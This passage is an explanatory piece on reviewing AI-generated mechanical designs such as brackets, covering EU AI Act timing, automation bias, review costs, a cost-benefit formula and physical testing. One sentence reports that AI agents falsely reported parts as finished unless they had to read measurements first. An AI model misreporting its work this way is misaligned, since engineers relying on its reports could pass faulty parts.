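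Even if a design tool counted as high-risk, Article 14 would not yet apply in December 2026. The European Union postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For machinery, the Commission will instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

The article might not help much with automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn an engineer about over-reliance, but the engineer's employer decides how much time to allow for checking.

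### Whether checking removes the time saved

The main objection to this checking is that it takes too long. The review above would take about four hours, while the unsupported designers in the 2025 bracket study worked for about one hour on average. If every generated part needs four hours of review, an engineer might as well draw it by hand.

A hand-drawn bracket also needs a load calculation, a plan for its bolts and a stress analysis. By the estimates in the table, the steps most specific to generated designs, comparing the loads with the study and measuring the part, take only about 25 minutes. The extra work probably takes longer than that, because someone drawing by hand does some of the thinking while drawing. The reviewer can also reuse the load calculation for all 20 shapes from a run and for later versions of the same bracket.

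Automatic measurement further reduces the work of checking. A program can check every hole in every version of a part, and agents that had to read such measurements before reporting a part as finished made far fewer false reports. Someone has to write and test the program first, so it saves effort sooner for a company that makes many similar parts.

A company needs a lot of evidence that its tool is reliable before it can stop inspecting individual parts. Tan calculates that it takes 299 independently checked results with no errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 1%. For a rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995. The evidence applies only to the same kind of part and the same version of the AI model.

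Engineers can instead match the effort to the consequences. In purely financial terms, a check is worth doing if:

p × d × C > c

Here p is the chance that the part has a fault, d is the chance that the check finds it, C is the cost of letting it through, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a review costs $400, 10% of parts have a fault, and the review finds 80% of them. If an engine bracket's failure would cost $50,000, the review saves an average of $4,000 per part. For a shelf bracket whose failure would cost $100, the same review saves an average of $8, so a quick measurement and a trial fit make more sense. Where a failure could injure someone, a company needs a minimum level of checking regardless of the formula's result.

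The engineer also has to estimate the consequences of failure separately from the design study. Someone who forgets that people will stand under the shelf may choose the quick check for a part that needs the full review.

Physical testing can replace some analysis. A technician who bolts a prototype to a copy of the engine mount will find out whether the socket fits. Loading the prototype to 1.5 times the expected force tests the material, manufacturing and shape together, and can reveal faults the simulation missed. The technician has to take the expected force from the independent calculation and repeat the test for the sideways load. One short test won't show how the bracket behaves after years of vibration, so the engineer still needs a fatigue analysis or a longer test. Testing also comes late. By then, correcting a wrong load that a reviewer could have found in an hour may require another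 solver run and a second prototype.
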